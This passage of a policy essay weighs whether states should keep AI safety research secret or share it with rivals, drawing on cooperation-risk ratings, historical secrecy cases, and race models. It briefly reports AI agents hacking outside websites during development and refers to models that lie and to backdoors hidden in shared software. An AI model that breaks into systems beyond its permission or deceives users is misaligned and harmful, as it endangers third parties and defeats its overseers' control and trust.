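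A strong argument against secrecy is that a rival's unreliable weapon can start a war by accident, so other countries may be safer if it works properly. Bucknall and colleagues cite the permissive action link, a device that prevents unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for it with the Soviet Union, because both countries benefited from preventing accidents.

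That precedent supports sharing some safety methods more than others. A permissive action link stops a weapon from going off without authorisation, but it doesn't make the weapon more accurate or more destructive. The early versions were also simple enough for American officials to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. A shutdown mechanism for an AI system might meet both conditions. But training a targeting model to recognise vehicles in bad weather both prevents accidents and helps the army hit its targets.

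A partial improvement can also be worse than none. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its owner to use but still too dangerous for everyone else. Suppose that using a system gives an army a benefit $b$ and has a probability $p$ of causing a disaster. The disaster would cost the army $\ell$ and other people $e$. The army will use the system if $b > p\ell$, but the benefit exceeds the total expected loss only if $b > p(\ell + e)$. The system is in the valley when

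$$\frac{b}{\ell + e} < p < \frac{b}{\ell}$$

If $b$ is 1, $\ell$ is 10 and $e$ is 90, the valley runs from 1% to 10%. At a 20% chance of disaster, the army does not use the system. If a foreign safety method reduces the chance to 5%, the army starts using it, and other people's expected loss rises from zero to 4.5. A method that reduced the chance to 0.5% would take the system out of the valley.

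The formula counts the army's benefit as a gain, but a country that the army might attack would not see it as one, and might prefer that the system never became reliable. Whether that preference is right depends partly on what the rival would do with an unreliable system. Secrecy may keep the system in storage if the rival would not use it until it was reliable. If the rival would use it anyway, secrecy only makes accidents more likely, and helping the rival make it reliable may still be worthwhile.

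There is little evidence about which of these is more common. No government is publicly known to have classified an alignment method, so this argument for secrecy remains largely untested. It also covers much more research than the others, because nearly any improvement in reliability could help an army. An official who accepted it without limits could use it to restrict most of the field.

### What Bucknall and colleagues recommend sharing

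Researchers in rival countries already work together on AI safety. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign author. They ask which parts of the field would be least risky for rival governments to work on together, and judge each part by four criteria:

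- It could advance the most capable AI systems in the world. This could happen because safety and capability improve together, or because a safety advance makes a system more suitable for deployment.
- It could improve a rival's strategic capabilities relative to those of the country in the lead.
- It could expose sensitive information about some other strategic technology.
- It could give a hostile partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software or misusing shared computers.

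The risk of making a rival's weapons more reliable has no criterion of its own. The point about deployment comes closest.

Bucknall and colleagues apply the criteria to four areas of work and rate each risk as minimal, moderate or somewhere between.

| Area | Advances the best systems | Advances a rival | Exposes sensitive information | Allows harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
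| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification mechanisms let one party confirm what another claims about its AI, such as how much computing power or which data it used to train a model. Work on them is less risky because it can be limited to claims that both parties already know about. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries may fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. An evaluation, by contrast, may discover something about a model that its owner did not know.

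Verification still has risks. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count its chips may learn about its security systems. A rival that helps design the verification mechanism might build in a secret way to fake compliance. To guard against this, Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing such mechanisms in the open and paying outsiders who find faults. They make an exception for some formal verification, because it can reveal properties of a system that its developers had not noticed and might use to improve it.

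Shared protocols are written procedures and standards for tasks such as reporting AI incidents, deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, and protecting model weights from theft. Bucknall and colleagues rate every risk here as minimal because negotiators write down what all parties already know and can avoid sensitive topics. Their main worry is political, since governments and companies have used standards bodies to advance their own interests.

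The ratings for protocols are convincing, but the reason for them also limits the value of sharing protocols. Sharing a protocol that contains only common knowledge gives a foreign laboratory no new scientific result, though it may make the laboratory's work safer by helping it adopt good practice. A government could therefore agree to many protocols and still keep all its important discoveries secret.

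Infrastructure includes software for running tests and large clusters of computers. Bucknall and colleagues consider it riskier because a cluster that can train a model for a safety experiment can also train one for an attack. Sharing a cluster partly offsets this risk, since each partner may be able to see what the others are doing on it. General testing software, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, carries much less risk because it probably reveals nothing sensitive about a country's existing systems.

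Evaluations rank below verification and protocols because they may involve weapons knowledge, techniques for getting the most out of a model, or access to the model itself. But the risk varies widely within the area. Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could safely work on the science of evaluation, such as how to tell whether a model saw the test questions during training.

These are expert judgements, based on arguments and examples rather than measurements. Bucknall and colleagues consider only the risks of cooperation and leave its specific benefits for later work. They don't advise governments to avoid infrastructure and evaluations altogether. Their ratings also exaggerate the danger of publishing a paper, because partners in a joint project may get access to each other's models and computers, which a foreign reader of a paper does not.

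### Comparing kinds of research

The table below shows how strongly each security reason supports withholding a typical result from each kind of research. It includes robustness, interpretability and alignment training, which Bucknall and colleagues did not rate as separate areas, and safety theory, which they did not rate. Safety theory is the mathematical and conceptual study of how AI systems might behave, and it need not involve any particular model. Entries without an asterisk adapt the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues, with "minimal" written as "weak". Those with an asterisk have no published rating and are judgements inferred from the arguments in this section.

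Dangerous-capability evaluation has a higher rating for subject matter than Bucknall and colleagues gave evaluations in general, because their category also includes harmless tests. Their sensitive-information rating for verification is listed here under exposed flaws, because the information they had in mind mostly concerns hardware and its security. Safety theory has low ratings because it reveals no flaw in a working system. Its rating for capabilities is still above zero because theory can contribute to dangerous technology. Bostrom points out that basic work in quantum and particle physics laid the theoretical foundations for the atomic bomb.

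| Kind of research | Exposes flaws in systems in use | Makes models more capable | Contains dangerous subject matter | Makes a rival's military AI reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Moderate* | Weak to moderate | Strong* | Weak* |
| Robustness | Strong for fielded systems, weak for public models* | Weak to moderate* | Weak* | Strong* |
| Interpretability | Weak to moderate* | Moderate* | Weak* | Moderate* |
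| Alignment training | Weak* | Strong* | Weak* | Strong* |
| Verification | Weak to moderate | Weak | Weak* | Moderate for formal verification, otherwise weak* |
| Safety theory | Weak* | Weak to moderate* | Weak* | Weak* |

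## What secrecy costs other developers and the state that imposes it

An official who withholds a safety result for security reasons may prevent some harm, but secrecy also has four costs:

- Other developers lack the result. A company that can't read about a way to detect lying may release a model that lies to its users.
- Other developers repeat the work. They spend money and researchers' time finding out something that somebody already knows.
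- Outsiders can't find errors like the one that the UK AI Security Institute found in an earlier lie detector.
- Researchers avoid closed projects, where they can publish little, so a secret programme has fewer people to choose from.

Missing results and repeated work mostly harm outsiders, while undetected errors and lost recruits mostly harm the secret project and therefore the state that funds it.

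### A model with numbers

Suppose a developer's usable safety knowledge is its own plus a fraction of everyone else's. If developer $i$ produces $k_i$ units of knowledge and can use a fraction $\phi_{ij}$ of what developer $j$ produces, its usable knowledge is

$$u_i = k_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \phi_{ij}\, k_j$$

As an illustration, suppose the fraction is 0.5 when $j$ shares its work with $i$ and 0.1 when $j$ keeps it secret. The first value is below 1 because some findings apply only to the model they came from, and using somebody else's method takes skill and computers. The second is above 0 because documents leak, staff change jobs and outsiders can infer something from a finished product.

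In a hypothetical example, a leading country produces 60 units of research, two allies produce 10 each and two outsiders produce 10 each. In an open world, everybody shares with everybody. In an allied-only world, the leader and its allies share only with one another, and each outsider keeps its work to itself. In a closed world, nobody shares.

| Usable knowledge | Open | Allied-only | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
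| Leader | 80 | 72 | 64 |
| Each ally | 55 | 47 | 19 |
| Each outsider | 55 | 19 | 19 |

When research moves from open to closed, the leader loses 20% of its usable knowledge and every other country loses about 65%. The leader loses less because it produced most of the knowledge itself. If countries share research only with allies, the allies avoid most of the loss, but outsiders are no better off than under complete closure. If the outsiders kept publishing, the leader would still have 80 units of usable knowledge, the same as when all research is open. The leader therefore has little reason to worry about missing results unless other countries respond by closing their own research.

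The table leaves out the other three costs. If both outsiders work out the same five units, each still has them, but the work has been done twice. Errors and lost recruits reduce what the leader itself produces. If they cut its usable output from 60 units to 48, closure leaves it with 52 units instead of 64, and 52 is 35% less than it would have in the open world. How much the leader loses through secrecy therefore depends largely on how much secrecy damages its own research.

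### Scientific exchange in the First World War

The First World War cut off most scientific exchange between the Allied countries and the Central Powers, led by Germany. Foreign journals arrived very late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or held them for one side only. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted scientists from the Central Powers. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used this break to measure how much scientists depend on foreign research.

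Iaria and colleagues collected the papers and references in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After 1914, the share of citations that went to recent research from the opposing camp fell by about 85%, relative to research from home. Citations to foreign work from before the war did not fall disproportionately, so they conclude that scientists probably hadn't seen the newer papers, rather than knowing about them and refusing to cite them.

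To measure the effect on output, the economists compared scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from abroad with those whose fields had relied on leading research from home. In the United States, for example, biochemists had depended on foreign work more than biologists had. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. General wartime disruption doesn't easily explain this gap, since both groups lived in the same country. The overall results also held when they left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons.

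Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. The most productive scientists also lost the most.

The 30% figure would be far too high for a single classified AI programme. The war interrupted nearly all exchange between the two camps, whereas a government that classifies some safety research leaves the rest of the field's work online. However, withholding even a few papers could be a significant loss if they were among the best.

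### Patent secrecy in the Second World War

Officials may well choose the best inventions to keep secret. Gross (2022) found in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that patents the American government ordered secret during the Second World War later received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. Reviewers looked for inventions that bore directly on the war and could help the enemy, and these were often important.

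The Patent Office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders during World War II, covering roughly one in 25 applications. The orders applied to fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. Inventors had no right to appeal them. In November 1945 the office lifted nearly all the orders at once.

This let Gross compare long and short periods of secrecy, because an invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with others of the same type and year, and checked whether the difference changed between early and late applications. He left out patents from the atomic bomb project, which stayed secret after the war.

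Among inventors without wartime research contracts, longer secrecy meant less later work building on their patents. Secret patents filed in 1945, which stayed secret for less time than those filed in 1940, were nearly 15% more likely to receive at least one later citation. The difference appeared in other people's patents filed three or four years after the original, and then faded. Gross interprets this as a lost generation of follow-on inventions. The secret ideas came back into use, but people who would have built on them in the meantime could not.

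He found no such loss for patents held by the government's research contractors, possibly because contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to trusted suppliers. This result fits the allied-only column of the model, in which members of a group still learn from one another but outsiders cannot learn from them.

Companies that had received secrecy orders for a large share of their patent applications in a field were also more likely to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Most of the effect came from small companies and those without government contracts. They may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks they probably did less research, because large companies would have found it easier than small ones to switch to trade secrets.

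Secrecy also seems to have kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy were in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 the difference was no longer significant.

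The policy did achieve its purpose. New technical words from secret patents became markedly more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the government began lifting the secrecy orders in large numbers.

Gross's findings on follow-on work probably apply to AI safety better than his findings on companies do. A secrecy order took away a company's patent as well as its freedom to publish, and losing the patent monopoly could discourage research even if disclosure had no value. AI safety researchers seldom depend on patents, but they do depend on reading one another's work, and a gap of three or four years would be very long in their field.

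### The two discoveries of public-key cryptography

Patent records can't easily show how often outsiders rediscovered a secret invention, but cryptography offers a well-documented example. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, perhaps by courier. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that this step was unnecessary in principle. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson then each found a practical method, Cocks in 1973 and Williamson soon afterwards. GCHQ kept all of this secret.

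Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the same basic idea in 1976. The following year, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised a system very similar to Cocks's. GCHQ didn't reveal its own discovery until December 1997.

Secrecy therefore delayed public knowledge of the idea by about six years and of a working method by about four. Only a handful of people repeated the work, so little effort was duplicated. The delay may not have mattered much either, since few people in the early 1970s had computers that could use the method.

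GCHQ seems to have gained little from secrecy. It apparently made no practical use of the method in the 1970s, whereas academics and companies later made it the basis of secure internet commerce. Diffie and Hellman also proposed digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. The early British papers had not suggested these. GCHQ did have a reason for silence, because part of its job is to read other people's messages and better public encryption would make that harder.

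The case also shows why ambitious researchers might avoid secret work. Diffie, Hellman, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman all received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Ellis died a few weeks before GCHQ made his work public.

Independent discovery may be less common than this example suggests, because historians can identify such a case only after outsiders have found the idea and the agency has admitted having it first. Secret methods that nobody outside has rediscovered are missing from the known cases.

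### The reactor flaw at Chernobyl

Outsiders had no realistic chance of rediscovering the flaw in the Soviet RBMK reactor, because only the Soviet Union built that type. The reactor's control rods absorbed neutrons, so lowering them was supposed to slow the nuclear reaction. But a length of graphite hung beneath each rod. When operators raised a rod all the way, water filled the bottom of its channel. When they lowered it again, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the lower part of the reactor briefly sped up.

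Engineers observed the effect in 1983 during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The designers informed other organisations and intended to make changes, but by April 1986 nobody had corrected the rods at Chernobyl. The operating instructions didn't warn the staff that an emergency shutdown could increase the power. Soviet authorities had also kept the lessons of a 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad from operators elsewhere.

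On 26 April 1986, during a test at Chernobyl, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button after raising nearly all the control rods. Power surged and the reactor exploded. Soviet officials at first mostly blamed the operators, who had broken several rules. In 1992 an international group of nuclear safety advisers revised its earlier account and gave the reactor's design much more weight.

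Secrecy was only one cause of the Chernobyl accident. The designers could have fixed the control rods without telling anybody, and the operators might have run the test even if they had known about the flaw. But knowing that the shutdown system could speed up the reaction would have given them a strong reason not to raise so many rods.

The people who lacked the warning worked for the state that was keeping the secret. Classified AI research could cause a similar problem if the engineers who know how a drone fails have clearances and the soldiers who operate it do not. The security argument for secrecy is strongest when few outsiders can examine a system, but then its operators have nobody else to learn from.

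### Kantrowitz's argument for openness

In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), Arthur Kantrowitz, a Dartmouth engineering professor who had run a large research laboratory, argued that openness strengthens the country that practises it. The title comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who had said that openness should be a democracy's best weapon. Kantrowitz accepted that less secrecy also helps rivals, but claimed that an open society gains more than its rivals do in a long peacetime competition.

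His main reason is that technology advances by trial and the elimination of error. Anyone can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing the powerful, but powerful people "cherish" some errors for reasons of money, politics or prestige. Critics can attack such an error in a journal when the science is open, but in a secret project they have to win a political fight inside the organisation, which they may lose even if they are right.

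Kantrowitz also thought that secret organisations get worse with time. Insiders learn that they can use secrecy to hide failures and advance their careers, and others copy them. He used this to explain why secrecy had worked in the Second World War, when the scientific organisations were new and their recruits still had the habits of open science. He believed the results would have been quite different if the country had entered the war with an old secrecy system.

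Kantrowitz's best evidence came from cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, had objected to academic research on codes because it might show other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz saw that this objection also implied, perhaps unintentionally, that if a handful of academics could find things that foreign governments' secret experts would miss, they could also find things that the agency's own experts had missed.

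Critics reply that Kantrowitz gave few examples and little evidence. Open societies did industrialise first, as he said, but they differed from others in many ways besides openness. Some secret organisations have done good technical work for decades with no obvious decline. GCHQ had long worked in secret when it discovered public-key cryptography, more than twenty years after the war. Private companies also develop products in secret and often do well, though they face competitors and customers who can punish their mistakes.

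The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, quoted in the blog post *Why openness is best*, says he can't think of any cryptographic system developed in secret in which outsiders found no flaws once they saw it. His examples include two systems from the National Security Agency. But he also says that almost all cryptographic systems are insecure, so flaws in the secret ones don't by themselves prove that secrecy caused them. His argument also depends on the observation that nearly all the secure systems came from public designs.

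Kantrowitz's claim that secrecy makes errors harder to correct is thus better supported than his claim that secret organisations inevitably decay. The first claim may be enough for AI safety, because a developer can often see that a chatbot gives bad answers but may have no independent way to tell whether a lie detector works, so it relies heavily on other researchers to check. Kantrowitz didn't want to publish everything. In missile defence, for example, he would have kept the designs of decoy warheads secret but opened the basic research on telling decoys from real warheads.

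### What companies withhold

If a government did not classify a safety result, the company that found it might still keep it secret. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post by a participant in a training programme for AI safety researchers, collected accounts from current and former employees of three leading developers:

- At OpenAI, Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that most of the safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of the research on extreme risks did appear. Steven Adler, who had left, said he had met resistance when publishing on those risks.
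- At Google DeepMind, according to a Financial Times report that the post cites, managers introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.
- At Anthropic, a senior researcher said that staff were "generally very free to publish" but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

These are a few people's recollections from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show the share of safety research that companies withhold. The post's author is confident that companies withhold some, but much less sure why. Many of the likely reasons are innocent, such as the time it takes to write a good paper or the fact that some results would help attackers. Others are commercial. A company may want customers to think that it alone is safe, or may prefer not to publicise a safety method it considers too expensive to use.

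The post compares this with self-driving cars. In a study by Sandhaus and colleagues, people in the industry described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. *The Singapore Consensus* gives a more hopeful view of AI developers, and in March 2025 four large ones agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But the published terms don't appear to cover methods for making models safer.

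Companies may also withhold the models themselves. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect developers to use a growing number of their most advanced systems only internally, perhaps for as long as those systems remain in service. Outsiders could not then check a company's published claims about them.

If a company would have kept a result secret anyway, government classification harms outsiders less than the open column of the model suggests. It still does some harm, because company secrets probably leak faster than classified ones. A former OpenAI employee told the post's author that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. An engineer who takes an idea to a new employer risks a lawsuit, but someone who takes one out of a classified programme risks prison. A company can also publish at any time, whereas American classification lasts ten years by default.

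### Secret research compared with none

Some military research would not be done without the military motive, so outsiders should compare secret research of this kind with no research. Suppose the leader's 60 units in the model all come from a defence programme and every other country publishes. An outsider has 55 units of usable knowledge if the programme publishes, 31 if it is secret and 25 if it doesn't exist. The outsider loses 24 units because the programme is secret, but has 6 more than it would without the programme.

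This changes if the programme hires people who would otherwise have done open research. For every unit of open work it displaces, an outsider loses half a unit. The outsider's gain of 6 units disappears once the programme displaces 12 units, a fifth of what it produces. More generally, secret research helps outsiders only if

$$\frac{\text{open work displaced}}{\text{secret work produced}} < \frac{\phi_{\text{secret}}}{\phi_{\text{open}}}$$

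The less a programme leaks, the less open research it can displace before outsiders would be better off without it.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) examines whether defence research displaces other research. It uses data on 26 industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years, and on French companies from 1980 to 2015. Governments may choose to support industries that are already growing or struggling, so a simple correlation between public and private spending could mislead. The paper therefore uses changes in defence budgets after events such as wars and terrorist attacks. These changes affect aerospace far more than textiles, whatever the commercial prospects of either.

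One study found that government funding for research increased private research spending instead of replacing it. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, private companies spent 5% to 6% more of their own money on research there the next year. Among individual French companies, the increase was about 1.2%.

The effect also held across countries. When foreign governments spent 10% more on research in an industry, companies in that industry at home spent 1.5% to 9.1% more on research, depending on how the economists measured closeness between countries. A measure based on education showed no significant effect. Research funded by foreign companies did not increase spending at home, and on some measures reduced it. Moretti and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because governments fund more basic research or require researchers to publish.

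If publication explains the benefit abroad, these results offer little support for secret programmes. The data don't separate classified research from open research, so the open part could account for the whole benefit. The study also measures spending rather than knowledge, and a foreign company might spend more because it couldn't read the American results and had to duplicate the work. The figures for foreign governments are less certain, because the economists did not use defence budgets to isolate the effect of those governments' spending.

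The finding that defence money doesn't displace private research may not apply to AI safety either. Displacement is more likely when specialists are scarce. In the study's simpler estimates, additional public money raised the number of research workers much more than their pay, which suggests that companies could find more workers to hire. Experienced alignment researchers are probably harder to find than aerospace engineers, at least for a few years, and a large defence programme could hire many of them away from open work.

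Comparing secret research with no research therefore makes more sense for some programmes than for others. Few organisations other than armed forces would pay for SABER's attacks on military vehicles and drones, so if DARPA keeps the results secret, other developers lose little they would otherwise have had. But companies, charities and civilian agencies already pay for alignment research, and a ministry that started a secret alignment programme would compete with them for the same researchers.

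## Whether a state gains by sharing safety knowledge with rivals

A government that cared only about its own citizens might still want a rival's AI to be safe, because an accident abroad can harm people at home. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A Chinese developer's agents could similarly hack into an American hospital's systems.

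*Towards mutually assured cooperation*, an essay on a discussion forum, argues that the first state to build a dominant AI would threaten all others, "whether through coercion or accidental loss of control". It recommends a joint AI programme under international oversight. Giving a rival a safety method is a far smaller step, which a state could take without a treaty.

### The sharing inequality

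The selfish case for sharing a method has four premises:

1. An AI accident in the rival's country could harm people at home.
2. The method would make such an accident less likely.
3. The rival would use the method, and would not soon have had it anyway.
4. The advantage that the home state gives up is worth less than the harm it avoids.

Let $p_0$ be the probability of an accident over the next decade if the rival lacks the method, and $p_1$ the probability if the rival uses it. Let $u$ be the probability that sharing makes the difference, meaning that the rival uses the method and would otherwise have gone without. If an accident would cost the home country $H$, and the lost advantage is worth $A$, the government gains by sharing when

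$$u\,(p_0 - p_1)\,H > A$$

In an invented example, an accident would cost the home country 400 billion dollars, the method would cut its probability from 5% to 3%, and there is a 50% chance that this reduction depends on sharing the method. The expected harm avoided by sharing is 0.5 × 0.02 × 400 billion, or 4 billion dollars. If the lost advantage is worth 3 billion, the government should share. Changing any one of these numbers can reverse the conclusion.

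| Case | Expected harm avoided (billion dollars) | Advantage lost (billion dollars) | Share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| The rival distrusts the method, so $u$ is 10% | 0.8 | 3 | No |
| Most of the harm stays abroad, so $H$ is 100 billion | 1 | 3 | No |
| The method also improves the rival's weapons | 4 | 6 | No |

The third case probably covers many ordinary AI failures. If a faulty model used by one country's pension ministry denies people their pensions, the victims live in that country, and a selfish government elsewhere has no reason to give up anything to prevent it. The argument for sharing applies better to accidents that cross borders, such as a runaway cyberattack, an engineered disease or a military system that fires by mistake.

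The lost advantage is the hardest quantity to estimate. Suppose losing a war would cost the home country 10 trillion dollars. Valuing the lost advantage at 3 billion dollars then assumes that sharing raises the probability of losing a war by 0.03 percentage points. If the true rise were 0.1 points, the cost would be 10 billion dollars and sharing would be a mistake. Nobody can estimate the effect of one safety method on a future war that precisely, so an official can reach either conclusion by adjusting a guess. Defence ministry officials may also give more weight to military losses, which are their responsibility, than to accidents in somebody else's laboratory.

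### How much sharing a selfish state leaves undone

If the same accident would cost the whole world 2 trillion dollars, including the 400 billion at home, sharing the method avoids an expected 20 billion in harm worldwide. The world therefore gains from sharing whenever the lost advantage is worth less than 20 billion. The selfish government will share only if the advantage is worth less than 4 billion, because only a fifth of the harm falls at home.

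Suppose the government has ten methods, each of which would prevent a different kind of accident and avoid 20 billion dollars of expected harm worldwide. Sharing the first would lose the government 1 billion of advantage, the second 3 billion, and so on up to 19 billion for the tenth. Sharing all ten would bring a worldwide net gain of 100 billion. The government shares only the first two, for a net gain of 36 billion.

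This calculation counts the whole lost advantage as a loss to the world. Some of it is a transfer, since a commercial advantage that one country loses may go to another, and this makes the shortfall larger. But if the rival uses its new advantage to attack a third country, the shortfall is smaller or disappears, because the world loses more than the home state does.

The rival could close part of the gap by offering a safety method of its own in return, since it has most to gain from preventing accidents on its own territory. But neither side can judge the other's method before seeing it, and a side that has seen it has no need to give anything in return. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem with selling information in 1962. Governments that expect to keep trading for years can manage it better, because a state that cheats loses later exchanges.

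### Risk compensation

The rival may respond to a safety method by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. If new systems are less likely to fail, the rival's leaders may build more of them, test them for less time or connect them to more weapons.

In the example, the method reduces the probability of an accident by 40% if the rival's activity stays the same. If the rival then runs 50% more systems, the probability is about 4.5% instead of 3%, and sharing avoids only 1 billion dollars of expected harm, which is too little to justify giving up 3 billion. If the rival increased its activity by more than two-thirds, accidents would become more likely than before the state shared the method. The "dangerous valley" that Guest and colleagues describe is an extreme case because the rival goes from not using a system to using it.

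Most evidence about risk compensation comes from other fields. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that American drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives saved. But *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belts saved lives, with no significant evidence that they made drivers more reckless.

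When safety improves, states in an AI race may increase their risk-taking more than drivers do. A state that thinks the first powerful AI will decide the balance of power has far more to gain from speed than a driver who saves a few minutes. Other countries would also suffer much of the harm from an AI accident, whereas drivers suffer much of the harm from their own crashes.

Compensation is also more likely with some methods than with others. If a method makes a model less work to align, its owner can use the freed resources to develop AI faster. A lie detector can have the opposite effect, because a rival that believed its models were honest might discover that they aren't and slow down.

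### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can go faster by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ builds the first powerful AI, and the race ends. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

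A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. When $e$ is 1, a team regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know that one leads the other by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the other team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under $s - \Delta$, which gives it an expected payoff of about $s - \Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it expects $s(1-e)$. Overtaking is better when $s$ is more than $\Delta/e$, so the leader loses if its safety is above that level. With a lead of $\Delta = 0.2$ and enmity of $e = 0.5$, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

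Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity can make the race more dangerous. They were surprised to find that information about capabilities also increases the risk. If two teams have enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows either capability and averages about 67% when both teams know both. A team that knows it is slightly behind can work out exactly how much safety it would have to give up to win, and the leader has to cut its own safety to keep the lead.

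The information in the model concerns how capable each team is, so this result is not about publishing safety research. No team in the model discovers a safety method, and every team always gives up one unit of speed for each unit of safety.

### Adding a safety method to the race

The model needs only a small change to include a safety method. Suppose the method halves the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety, from one unit to half a unit. The lead is still 0.2 and the enmity 0.5. The table shows the highest safety the leader can choose without tempting the other team to overtake.

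| Who has the method | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.4 | 60% |
| Only the trailing team | 0.27 | 73% |
| Both teams | 0.8 | 20% |
| Only the leader | 1 | 0% |

A trailing state that discovers the method should give it to the leader, because this cuts the chance of disaster from 73% to 20%. If the leader discovers the method and shares it, the trailing state can overtake without giving up as much of its own safety, so the leader has to cut corners to stay ahead. Under these assumptions, both would be better off if the leader kept the method to itself, because the trailing state prefers a safe defeat to a 20% chance of disaster.

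This is a serious argument against sharing in a close race. It weakens as the lead grows, because with a lead of 0.25 or more, the leader can share the method and still be completely safe. It also depends on the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In the sharing inequality, the accident comes from the rival's system, whether or not the rival is ahead. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 happened during development and testing, when no one had won a race. If trailing developers can also cause serious accidents, the leader has a reason to help them that the racing model leaves out.

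### Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's race

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) relaxes the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In its model, a higher score only raises a team's chance of winning, and the race is more "decisive" if a small lead raises that chance a lot. As in the earlier model, teams trade safety for performance, and a disaster harms everyone.

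"Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races" finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by more. It also finds that making capabilities public can raise or lower the risk. Rivals may compete less if they learn they are far apart, since the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little fear of losing, but they may cut corners on safety if they learn they are close.

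Emery-Xu and colleagues do not model the sharing of safety methods either. But their result bears on what a government should publish, because safety work varies in how much it reveals about capabilities. A rival can learn how advanced a secret model is from a report that it passed a test of dangerous cyber capabilities, but would learn very little about the government's best system from a paper on detecting lies in public models. On these models of the race, the case for publishing test results depends on how close the race is, but the case for publishing methods mostly does not.

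### Permissive action links

The United States faced this choice with permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks publicly at a conference in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would consider adopting them.

Later governments were less willing to share. The Clinton administration decided not to share the locks with China in the 1990s, nor did the Bush administration share them with Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001. Sanger and Broad (2007) reported in the *New York Times* article *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* that the United States spent almost $100 million on other help for Pakistan, such as training and equipment to guard nuclear sites. Lawyers doubted that sharing the locks was legal, and American officials feared that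 Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons. Pakistani officials feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch to disable their bombs.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), a study of American nuclear safety assistance, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the technology itself, along with politics, helps explain when rivals can cooperate. Soviet engineers could develop a simple lock for nuclear weapons once they had the general idea. Later locks were more complex and built deep into the warhead, so explaining how to install one could mean discussing the warhead's design. Much of the skill was also tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and can't easily write down.

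Detailed help therefore needed long contact between scientists who trusted one another. American and Russian weapons laboratories had such contact in the 1990s and early 2000s, when their staff worked together on storing and monitoring nuclear material. A similar exchange with Chinese laboratories began in 1994 but ended in 1999, amid accusations in Congress that China had stolen American weapons designs.

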